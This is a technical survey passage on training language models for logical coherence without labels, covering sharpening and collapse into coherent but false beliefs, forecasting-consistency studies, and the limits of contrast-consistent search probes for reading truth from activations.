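The guarantee also assumes that the credences move to the nearest coherent point, but a network in training can become coherent by moving to a different one. Dragonevskiy found two patterns in collapsed training runs. In one, the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer had much to do with the truth, as would happen in a model near a false corner of the coherent set.

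### Sharpening a coherent list always risks a loss

The guarantee disappears once a list is coherent. Suppose the list $q$ comes from a distribution $\pi$ over worlds, and consider moving to another list $r$. The expected Brier score of $r$, calculated with the original probabilities, is

$$\sum_j \pi_j |w_j - r|^2 = V(q) + |r-q|^2.$$

This is the earlier formula for a single forecast, summed over the propositions. Staying at $q$ gives an expected score of $V(q)$, so moving to $r$ makes the expected score worse by the squared distance between $q$ and $r$. If the score worsens by that much on average, it worsens by at least that much in some world to which $q$ gives positive probability. Predd and colleagues prove that, for the other scoring rules they cover, no other forecast does at least as well as a given coherent one in every world.

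A claim held with credence 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Raising the credence to 1 lowers the penalty from 0.16 to 0 if the claim is true and raises it from 0.36 to 1 if the claim is false. Under the original credence, the expected penalty rises by $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$, to 0.40.

In the weather example, the credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" are incoherent, and the nearest coherent point is about (0.567, 0.667, 0.233). Rounding each of these to 0 or 1 gives (1, 1, 0), which is also incoherent. To become fully certain and stay coherent, the model has to reverse at least one of its three leanings. Reversing only the first gives cold and rainy, reversing only the second gives warm and dry, and reversing only the third gives warm and rainy. The objective scores these three results equally. Suppose training ends at cold and rainy, the most probable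 world under the corrected credences.

| Actual weather | Brier score of the original credences | After moving to the nearest coherent point | After becoming certain of cold and rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.890 | 0.887 | 2 |
| Warm and dry | 0.690 | 0.687 | 2 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0 |
| Cold and dry | 0.890 | 0.820 | 1 |

Becoming coherent helps in every row, though only slightly in most, while becoming certain helps in one row and makes the other three much worse. Becoming certain raises the expected score under the corrected credences from 0.647 to 1.133, but it lowers the sharpening penalty $V$ from 0.647 to 0. The two figures disagree because $V$ uses the new credences both as the predictions to be scored and as the probabilities of the worlds. Once the model is certain of cold and rainy weather, the formula assigns zero probability to every world where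 that is wrong.

Sharpening can still be the right thing to do. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to each of a set of claims, and 90% of them are true. Its average Brier score on them is 0.18, and raising all these credences to 1 would improve it to 0.10. If only 60% of the claims were true, matching the credence, the same change would worsen the average from 0.24 to 0.40. The credences are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires checking the claims.

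### No further logical test can reject a coherent falsehood

Andrews explains why no stricter logical test of a given set of answers can catch the false worlds. De Finetti's theorem is what decision theorists call a representation theorem. Such theorems say that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some well-defined belief or objective could have produced it. Tests of rationality usually rely on the easy half: a rational agent would never give these answers, so whoever gives them is not rational. Andrews relies on the other half, which implies that if a model's credences pass the full coherence test, some probability distribution over the consistent worlds produces exactly those credences. Any other test that follows from the laws of probability must pass every such distribution, so it must pass this model too.

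A model at a false corner of the coherent set gives the same answers as a perfectly rational agent who is certain of that false world, so it passes the test. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is coherent whichever events the forecaster is asked about.

The argument holds for a fixed set of answers, but a tester can always ask more questions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events never lowers their measure of incoherence, so a model that passes on 14 events may fail on 30. Asking more questions catches models whose false beliefs don't fit together, but it can't catch every model with false beliefs, because any consistent set of answers to a short list of questions is part of some complete, logically possible description of the world. A model that answers every new question from that description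 stays coherent however long the list grows. Dragonevskiy's example is a "coherent flat-earther", against whom no combination of bets on logically related claims makes a sure profit. Such a person would also have to hold false beliefs about satellite photographs, time zones and much of physics, but logic allows that.

Andrews considers this neutrality an advantage of the method, because a developer can reduce the violations to zero without specifying which probabilities the model should have. He makes the same argument about choices. By Afriat's theorem, a set of purchases at known prices and budgets is consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when it passes a certain test, and many different utility functions may explain the same purchases. A model that passes the tests for both beliefs and preferences could have well-defined beliefs and a well-defined goal that are both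 terrible.

He concludes that "coherence is not enough". He recommends using the penalties to measure models and to supplement other training signals, but not as the only training objective. They can be used alongside methods such as calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen and so needs the outcomes. Neither coherence nor good calibration on many events guarantees the other.

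## What decides which world training ends in

Every consistent world gets the same best score, so the objective doesn't determine which one a training run ends in. That depends in large part on the model's credences before training starts.

### Small leanings become certainty

Suppose a model gives a claim the credence $q$ and its negation $1-q$. The pair is coherent, so only the confidence penalty matters. It is $V = 2q(1-q)$, and its slope is $2(1-2q)$. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves $q$ in small steps against the slope:

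$$q_{\text{new}} = q - 2\eta(1-2q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_{\text{new}} - 0.5 = (1+4\eta)(q - 0.5),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by the same factor. With $\eta = 0.05$ the factor is 1.2, and a credence of 0.51 reaches 1 after 22 steps. A credence of 0.49 reaches 0 in the same number of steps. At exactly 0.5 the slope is zero and the credence doesn't move, but the slightest disturbance starts it off in one direction or the other. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search pushes the same way.

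If the two credences contradict each other, training favors the larger one. For example, a model might start at 0.55 for the claim and 0.60 for its negation, with the coherence penalty $(a+b-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$. The coherence penalty lowers both credences equally, while the confidence term widens the gap between them. Training ends with the claim at 0 and the negation at 1, even though the model's initial credence in the claim was above 0.5.

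A language model computes all its credences from shared parameters, so a training step that raises its credence in one answer also changes its credence in others. Whether it ends up believing a claim can therefore depend on the other questions in the training set and their order. Runs that differ only in their random seed can also end with opposite beliefs.

Dragonevskiy offers a simple account of where a leaning of 0.51 might come from. In it, half the people who wrote the model's training text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly uses the style of a question as evidence of which group the writer belongs to. Its credence in the claim is $(1+\rho)/2$ in one style and $(1-\rho)/2$ in the other, where $\rho$ measures how closely style follows opinion. If $\rho$ is 0.02, these credences are 0.51 and 0.49.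 Sharpening each separately would make the model certain of the claim in one style and certain of its opposite in the other. Requiring the two answers to match would bring both credences to 0.5, where a tiny disturbance decides whether the model ends up accepting or rejecting the claim.

In this account, the model's credence reflects what people write. If 60% of writers believed a popular misconception and their style didn't reveal their opinions, the model's credence in it would be 0.6, and sharpening would raise it to 1.

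### What training cannot add

Suppose a compound is new, and nothing anyone has written bears on whether it is toxic to fish. The text the model learned from would then be the same whether or not the compound is toxic. The starting model, the training questions and, with the same random seed, every step of training would also be the same. The model would end up with the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

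The general version uses mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write $W$ for the actual world, $M$ for the starting model, $X$ for the training inputs and $A$ for the trained model's answers. Apart from random choices that have nothing to do with $W$, the answers depend only on $M$ and $X$. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

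$$\mathrm{MI}(W; A) \le \mathrm{MI}(W; M, X).$$

The trained answers can't contain more information about the actual world than the starting model and the training inputs did together. The inputs may contain some, for instance if a question about one mountain mentions the height of another.

The limit applies to everything stored in the starting model, including information that doesn't show up in its answers, so training can make the answers more accurate by drawing out that information. But a model can have the information and still answer inaccurately. A model that gets every yes-or-no question wrong carries as much information about the world as one that gets them all right, because reversing its answers would recover the truth.

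Researchers who can see only the answers face a similar limit. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) uses the logical links between a model's answers to prove lower bounds on its miscalibration. For example, suppose a model's answers to "the label is X" average 0.7 over many inputs, and its answers to "the label is not X" average 0.5. The true frequencies must add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.2, so even without labels we know that their errors total at least 0.2. In a preregistered study of four predictors on two data sets, all seven final tests gave a positive bound, from 0.029 to 0.194.

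The bound is zero for a predictor whose answers are always coherent, which Kato reads as "not refuted". Training a model until it is coherent would therefore bring the bound to zero even if its calibration got worse, removing the evidence that something was wrong.

### Sharpening claims or sharpening worlds

How an objective measures confidence also affects where training ends, even when every consistent world ties for the best score. Suppose claims A and B can't both be true, and a model has coherent credences of 0.40 in A, 0.35 in B, and 0.25 in neither being true.

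If the penalty is $a(1-a) + b(1-b)$, its slopes start at $1-2a = 0.2$ and $1-2b = 0.3$. Both are positive, so gradient descent lowers both credences. The slopes get steeper as the credences fall, and both credences end at 0. The credences stay coherent throughout, so the coherence penalty never counteracts this. The model becomes certain that neither claim is true, although this was initially the least likely of the three worlds.

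For the three worlds "A", "B" and "neither", with probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$, the penalty is $\sum_j \pi_j(1-\pi_j)$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, its slope for each world is $-2\pi_j$. The slopes are −0.8, −0.7 and −0.5, and their average is −0.667. To keep the total at 1, each probability moves by this average minus its own slope.

| | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
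| Initial rate of change, sharpening claims | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Initial rate of change, sharpening worlds | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Final probability, sharpening claims | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final probability, sharpening worlds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When training sharpens the distribution over worlds, the probability of "neither" falls to 0 first, leaving A with 0.6 and B with 0.4. A then goes to 1. Lowering entropy gives the same result, because it also keeps the most probable world the most probable. Only one distribution over the three worlds can produce the two credences, so the entropy term that Hess and Levine suggest picks A in this example.

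We can remove the difference between the two penalties by adding "neither A nor B is true" as a third proposition. The penalties on the separate propositions then sum to the penalty on the three worlds. Training now ends in A, as long as the coherence penalty is strong enough to keep the three credences adding up to 1. The model learns nothing new from the added proposition, because the first two credences already determined the third.

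The first result, "neither", also has some merit. Under the model's original probabilities, the expected number of wrong claims out of two is 0.75 for "neither" and 0.95 for "A". Sharpening each claim separately picks the more likely answer to each, but the combination can still be an unlikely world.

### Confidence terms that favour one world

Some confidence terms do break the tie, including one that Hess and Levine propose. They want the probe to be decisive so that its output carries as much information as possible about the language model's internal state. They find the least decisive distribution over worlds, which is an even split when decisiveness is measured by entropy, and the credences $u$ that it produces. Their term rewards the probe for moving its coherent credences away from $u$.

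In the weather example, the worlds for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and their average is $u = (1/2, 1/2, 1/4)$. If we measure distance by the sum of squared differences, the warm and rainy world scores

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac{9}{16} = \tfrac{17}{16},$$

while each of the other three scores

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac{9}{16}.$$

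The objective now has a single best answer, which is that the day is warm and rainy.

This preference comes from the choice of propositions. "Warm and rainy" is true in only one of the four worlds, so its average is 1/4, and that world lies farther from the average than the others. If we replace it with "warm or rainy", which is false only on a cold and dry day, then cold and dry scores 17/16 and the others 9/16. With only "warm" and "rainy" on the list, all four worlds score the same. They also tie if the list contains all 14 events that are true in some but not all of the four worlds, like the 14 events about a stock's return that Andrews and Sarkar used.

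The starting credences still matter under this term. Each of the four worlds is a local minimum of the objective, so any small move away from it makes the score worse. A model that starts close to "warm and dry" can therefore settle there even though "warm and rainy" has a better score.

### When the starting model leans towards the truth

The examples so far show that the objective doesn't determine the final world. In practice the result still isn't random, because a pretrained model's starting credences come from a great deal of text, much of it accurate. Hess and Levine observe that language models sometimes express beliefs they "know" to be false, for instance because the prompt contains false statements. If a model's internal leanings are right on 80% of 20 unrelated questions, sharpening them gives 16 correct answers, while a consistent world drawn at random would average 10.

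Training on coherence can also spread knowledge from one question to another. Kato describes a model that always gives A the correct credence, 1 or 0, but always gives "not A" a credence of 0.5. Its answers to each question are perfectly calibrated on their own, because "not A" is true half the time. A coherence penalty and a confidence term together push the larger credence in the pair to 1 and the smaller to 0. When A is true, the pair moves from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0), and when A is false, it moves from (0, 0.5) to (0, 1). The model is now always right about both questions, without having seen a label. If its answers about A had been reversed, the same training would have made it wrong about both.

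Whether label-free training helps therefore depends on how often the starting model's leanings are right, and on whether they are right where its answers conflict. Forecasting is a good way to test both, because the outcomes eventually become known.

### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. For each forecaster, they measured how badly its answers broke ten consistency rules, using the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against those answers. They compared these violations with the forecasters' Brier scores. Lower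 is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Measure compared with the Brier score | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Claim and a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Two claims and their conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conjunction computed from a conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
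| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy best. Under this rule, the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both P and Q. Negation, the rule that contrast-consistent search relies on, predicted accuracy reasonably well on one set of questions, but its relationship with accuracy had the wrong sign on the other.

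As the last row of the table shows, errors on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the ten rules did by this measure, so part of the correlation may reflect that stronger models do better at everything. Paleka and colleagues raise this possibility and add that they tested a limited selection of forecasters. Their other measure, which compares each violation with what random noise would produce, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

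Andrews and Sarkar's later study of stock forecasts points the same way, with a correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models. Several of those models had training data from after the dates in question, so they could have seen the outcomes. Memorising the outcomes would make a model both coherent and accurate, which would inflate the correlation. The models' Brier scores of about 0.2 suggest that memorisation was limited. The ranking by accuracy is also much less certain than the ranking by coherence, since 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

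The link between consistency and accuracy is weaker where models are likely to share a human mistake. Paleka and colleagues cite 2023 work by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how much models repeat human falsehoods. We would expect this if a model has learned a misconception thoroughly enough to repeat it in any wording.

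### Making a model more consistent

These correlations all compare different models. Paleka and colleagues tested whether making one model more consistent would also make it more accurate. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates logically related ones, and gets a forecast for each from GPT-4o mini. It treats these forecasts as prices, finds the consistent ones that a trader would move them to, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. The researchers also ran the procedure on its own output, repeating it up to four times.

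The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the rules the procedure enforced, and the gains mostly grew with each repetition. They did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary. The runs used one small model and enforced only three of the ten rules. The procedure also adjusts answers without training the model or rewarding confidence.

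This result is consistent with the theorem that removing a contradiction improves the score in every world, because the theorem covers the total score on the related questions. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and the correction moves both to about 0.55. If the claim is false, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to about 0.30 on the paraphrase and worsens from 0.25 to about 0.30 on the original. The total improves, as the theorem guarantees, but only by 0.005. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, which can get worse.

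Paleka and colleagues conclude that a forecaster can do well on consistency without predicting outcomes more accurately, and that a model trained for consistency could "Goodhart" it, raising its score without becoming more accurate. They suggest using an adversarial model to look for checks the forecaster is likely to fail.

Dragonevskiy has since trained models against such an adversary. The training cut the profit the adversary could make from contradictions between claims and their negations by two orders of magnitude. In every run, coherence also improved on a more complex logical pattern left out of training. But half of these runs collapsed into uninformative answers, so better coherence on new patterns didn't show that a model had kept its knowledge. After Dragonevskiy added a calibration term to the objective, the runs met all their preregistered criteria with no loss of accuracy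 on the task. Dragonevskiy doesn't claim that the method reduces factual errors.

Andrews lists other evidence that training can make models more coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023) improved coherence by training models on their own output, using synthetic data, and Kim and colleagues (2026) did so by fine-tuning on a self-consistency loss. Qiu and colleagues (2026) got performance gains that carried over to new tasks, but they trained on demonstrations from an external model that reasons by Bayes' rule, which gave the trained model information it didn't already have.

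Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting actual outcomes correctly, and its violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell, although the training didn't target consistency. The real probabilities are coherent, so a model whose forecasts are all close to them can't be very inconsistent. However, the outcomes used in this training are labels.

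## Reading truth off one direction in the model's activations

Burns and colleagues look for information that a model has stored but doesn't express in its answers. They leave the model unchanged and read its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. If a list has $d$ numbers, each text gives a point in $d$ dimensions. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a truth direction in this space, along which true and false statements separate.

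### How the search works

The method starts from unlabeled yes-or-no questions. For each question $q_i$, the researchers write one text that answers yes and another that answers no, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, form a contrast pair, in which one text is true and the other is false. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ at the end of each text.

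The two texts also differ in their last word, which has nothing to do with truth. A probe that detected only this word would give 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. It would never contradict itself, and it would answer yes to everything. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

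$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

The probe then turns each normalised activation into a credence,

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training starts from a random $\theta$ and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to lower the coherence penalty plus the confidence term, averaged over all questions:

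$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

Burns and colleagues train ten probes from different random starts and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The probe's credence that the answer is yes is the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$. This is above 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$. Both credences use the same $b$, so the offset cancels, and the probe answers yes when

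$$\theta \cdot d_i > 0, \qquad \text{where } d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-).$$

In other words, the answer depends only on which side of a flat boundary through the origin the difference $d_i$ falls.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, identifying topics and answering questions about a passage. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own outputs averaged 67.2%, after a correction that forced them to give each answer equally often. A linear probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%.

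In one case the activations held much more information than the outputs. DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, was given product reviews with no blanks, so there was little reason to expect its outputs to be informative. The outputs were 71.6% accurate, while CCS, which uses the activations, was 93.7% accurate.

### Every yes-or-no feature has a perfect probe

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Their first theorem starts with any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The rule could be the correct answer, a coin flip, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. Its loss is

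$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

because the first bracket cancels and one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. No probe can do better, and this one gives exactly the answers in $h$. The theorem is a special case of the tie between consistent worlds, with a perfect probe for each world.

The second theorem covers probes with nonzero loss, which includes all trained probes. Given any probe $p$ and any list of answers $g$, we can construct a new probe that gives the answers in $g$. It keeps $p$'s credences on questions where $p$ already agrees with $g$, and replaces each credence $c$ with $1 - c$ on the rest. For example, credences of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.6 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.4, which changes the answer from yes to no and leaves the coherence penalty at 0.25.

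The confidence term does change, from 0.36 to 0.01, because the original formula rewards a credence near 0 and ignores one near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an accident of the formula and replace the term with

$$\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2,$$

which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, the new probe has the same loss as the old one on every question but gives the answers in $g$. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe's answers are true.

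Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem shows that a linear probe can produce these answers from a real model's activations, or that training would find such a probe. Training could still find the truth in practice if something about the model, the prompts or the training procedure favours it.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting a second feature in the texts and checking which one the probes found. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind; T5-11B, one of the models in the original study; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS changed only the probe's starting values.

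In the first experiment, the researchers gave Chinchilla each film review twice, once followed by a statement that it was positive and once by a statement that it was negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. The probes classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, chance level, with them. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, though probes from other seeds did not.

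The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately, and their output depended little on the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect became clear only after the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

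In the third experiment, the task was to pick the topic of a short text. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. It never gave her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company but did well on other topics, so they were not simply bad probes. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate throughout. The probes on T5-11B had mostly learned whether a text was about a company, and scored about 60% on everything else.

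Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the probes had found Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, a probe could do equally well by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the text or whether the two words differed. A more serious limitation is that the planted features were unusually prominent, since texts in real datasets rarely end in a random word like "Banana" or "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more natural test on the TruthfulQA benchmark, without planting any features. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths made the probes more accurate, although the questions and answers were the same. The differences between prompts were less systematic in the other two models. A user without labels could not tell which prompt to choose.

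### How a banana probe can have a low loss

These results puzzled some readers. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same credence. Its coherence penalty is 1 on every question, while a probe that gives 0.4 to everything has a total loss of only 0.2. The "Banana" probe also never favors either answer, since the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ is always 0.5.

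The explanation involves a different feature, one that combines the planted word with the label. The table shows the credences each of the two probes would give.

| End of the text | Simple "Banana" detector | Combination of word and label |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combination is the probe that the first theorem constructs. It has zero loss, and it classifies every banana review as "positive" and every shed review as "negative". Normalisation doesn't remove it, because subtracting the averages removes only the overall difference between "positive" and "negative" texts. The combination is 1 in half of the texts of each kind, so its average is the same for both.

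Whether a linear probe could use this combination is less clear. A combination of this type, called an exclusive or (XOR), is 1 when one of two features is present without the other, and here it appears in mirrored form. Write $s(a,b)$ for any score that adds a fixed amount for each feature. Then

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),$$

so the first pair can't both score high while the second pair both score low. A linear probe can detect the combination only if the model has given it a direction of its own.

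Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, argued that language models represent XORs of arbitrary features, meaning whether exactly one of two features is present. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, thought the claim was absurd and set out to refute it. The test used Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on statements about where cities are and their negations, half with "Alice:" in front and half with "Bob:". The task gives the model no reason to track whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, but a linear probe detected this with near-perfect accuracy. Marks conceded that Shah was right after the probe still worked when the negated and unnegated statements were centred separately, which made "not" itself undetectable.

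A commenter who tried a similar test on another model got weaker results, with over 90% accuracy on each feature alone but at most 75% on the combination. Detecting whether at least one feature is present, instead of exactly one, is enough to get 75%, because the two rules agree in three of the four cases. Marks's result removes the main reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't show directly what the banana probes had learned, because Marks didn't test Chinchilla.

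The truth feature in these experiments is also a combination of this kind, because whether "the sentiment of this example is positive" is true depends on both the label in the text and the content of the review. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would remove truth along with the banana feature.

### Ordinary statistics does nearly as well

The coherence penalty contributes little to the accuracy of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences $d_i$ and answered yes or no according to which side of zero each difference fell on along that direction. This method used no penalty or gradient descent and got 70.1% of the answers right, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

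Farquhar and colleagues also found that PCA and k-means, a method that sorts points into clusters, did about as well as CCS on Chinchilla and varied less between seeds. PCA and CCS gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. They concluded that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that CCS doesn't exploit any special structure of knowledge.

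PCA isn't quite free of that structure, though. Write $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the projections of $\tilde\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ onto a direction. PCA looks for the unit direction with the largest average of

$$(u_i - v_i)^2 = u_i^2 + v_i^2 - 2u_iv_i.$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last is large when the two scores have opposite signs. So PCA also rewards confidence and consistency, though more crudely, and its agreement with CCS can't show that these properties are irrelevant. Any feature that differs strongly within the pairs will score well with both methods, whether or not it is truth.

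Salience, meaning how prominent a feature is in the activations, therefore matters most. The remaining experiments of Farquhar and colleagues fit this account. When they added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic questions on Chinchilla, the correct answer still varied along the first principal component and the planted word along the second, so PCA still found the correct answer. On T5-11B, a probe trained with labels could solve the topic questions, but every label-free method was near chance, probably because the information was present but not prominent. Canavan and colleagues (2026) stress-tested newer label-free methods for the same problem.

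Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how much of the accuracy depends on training. On datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%, untrained probes with random directions already did very well. CCS did better, but its lead over them was smaller than its lead over the 50% expected from guessing. Roger also trained 20 probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly along the sequence. On UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. A search for truth in that model could therefore reasonably return any of at least 20 separate directions.

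### How much a straight boundary rules out

The loss doesn't rule out any list of answers, so the assumption that truth lies along a single direction has to help exclude the false ones. How many lists it excludes depends on the number of questions and the number of dimensions, and a result Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the exact count.

In two dimensions, we can count the lists of answers a line can produce by turning it. Suppose there are $N$ points on a sheet of paper, and a line through the origin separates the points labeled yes from those labeled no. As the line turns, one label flips each time it passes a point. It passes each point twice in a full turn, so it produces $2N$ different lists of answers. With three points, that is 6 of the 8 possible lists, and with ten points it is only 20 of 1,024.

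For $d$ dimensions, Cover assumed that the points are in general position, which means that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of lists that a flat boundary through the origin can produce. Adding one more point leaves every old list possible, with the new point on at least one side. Both sides are possible exactly when a boundary that gives the old list can pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through a point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ such lists, and

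$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

When $N \le d$, the sum covers every binomial coefficient and the count is $2^N$, so a linear probe can produce any answers at all. At $N = 2d$, the sum covers exactly half of the coefficients, and the probe can produce half of the lists. After that the share falls quickly. These are the figures for ten dimensions:

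| Questions | Possible lists of answers | Lists a linear probe can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 585,500,736 | 0.05% |

Even with 40 questions, more than half a billion lists remain.

Real activations have far more dimensions. Roger gives 1,024 for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J, both of which Burns and colleagues tested. Most of their datasets supplied 600 training questions. With one prompt per question, there are fewer questions than dimensions in both models, so a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers. Burns and colleagues normally trained on all of their prompt wordings together, about nine per dataset. That gives about 5,400 pairs, or 1.3 per dimension for GPT-J and 5.3 for UnifiedQA. But because these are nine versions of the same 600 questions, they probably constrain the probe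 less than 5,400 different questions would. A low loss requires somewhat more than the right answers, because the two texts in each pair should also fall on opposite sides of the probe's boundary.

With this much freedom, a probe can fit its training questions without having found anything general. Roger saw signs of this in CCS, which often fitted the training data closely but sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, worse than always guessing 0.4. Its answers were still usually right, because they depend only on which of the two credences is larger. Accuracy on new questions is therefore better evidence for a truth direction than a good fit, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

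Normalisation does exclude two lists of answers, all yes and all no, because the differences $d_i$ add up to zero and a probe can't put them all on the same side. This makes the method less reliable when the true answers are unbalanced. Suppose that the differences before normalisation are $m$ when the answer is yes and $-m$ when it is no, and that 90% of the answers are yes. Their average is $0.8m$, and subtracting it moves the yes questions to $0.2m$ and the no questions to $-1.8m$. The yes questions are now close to the boundary, where a little noise can put them on the wrong side. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) found that the method performs worse on unbalanced data. Burns and colleagues had balanced all of their datasets, which requires labels.

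When there are many more questions than dimensions, requiring the probe to be linear rules out nearly every arbitrary list of answers. It leaves the features that the model itself encodes along a direction, which in Chinchilla evidently included Alice's opinion.

### Truth and its exact opposite

CCS can never rule out the list that gets every answer wrong. Replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ and $b$ with $-b$ changes every credence $p$ to $1-p$, which flips every answer. A claim and its negation still have opposite values, so the new probe is just as coherent, and it has the same score under the corrected loss. At best, the search can sort statements into two groups with opposite truth values, but it can't identify which group is true.

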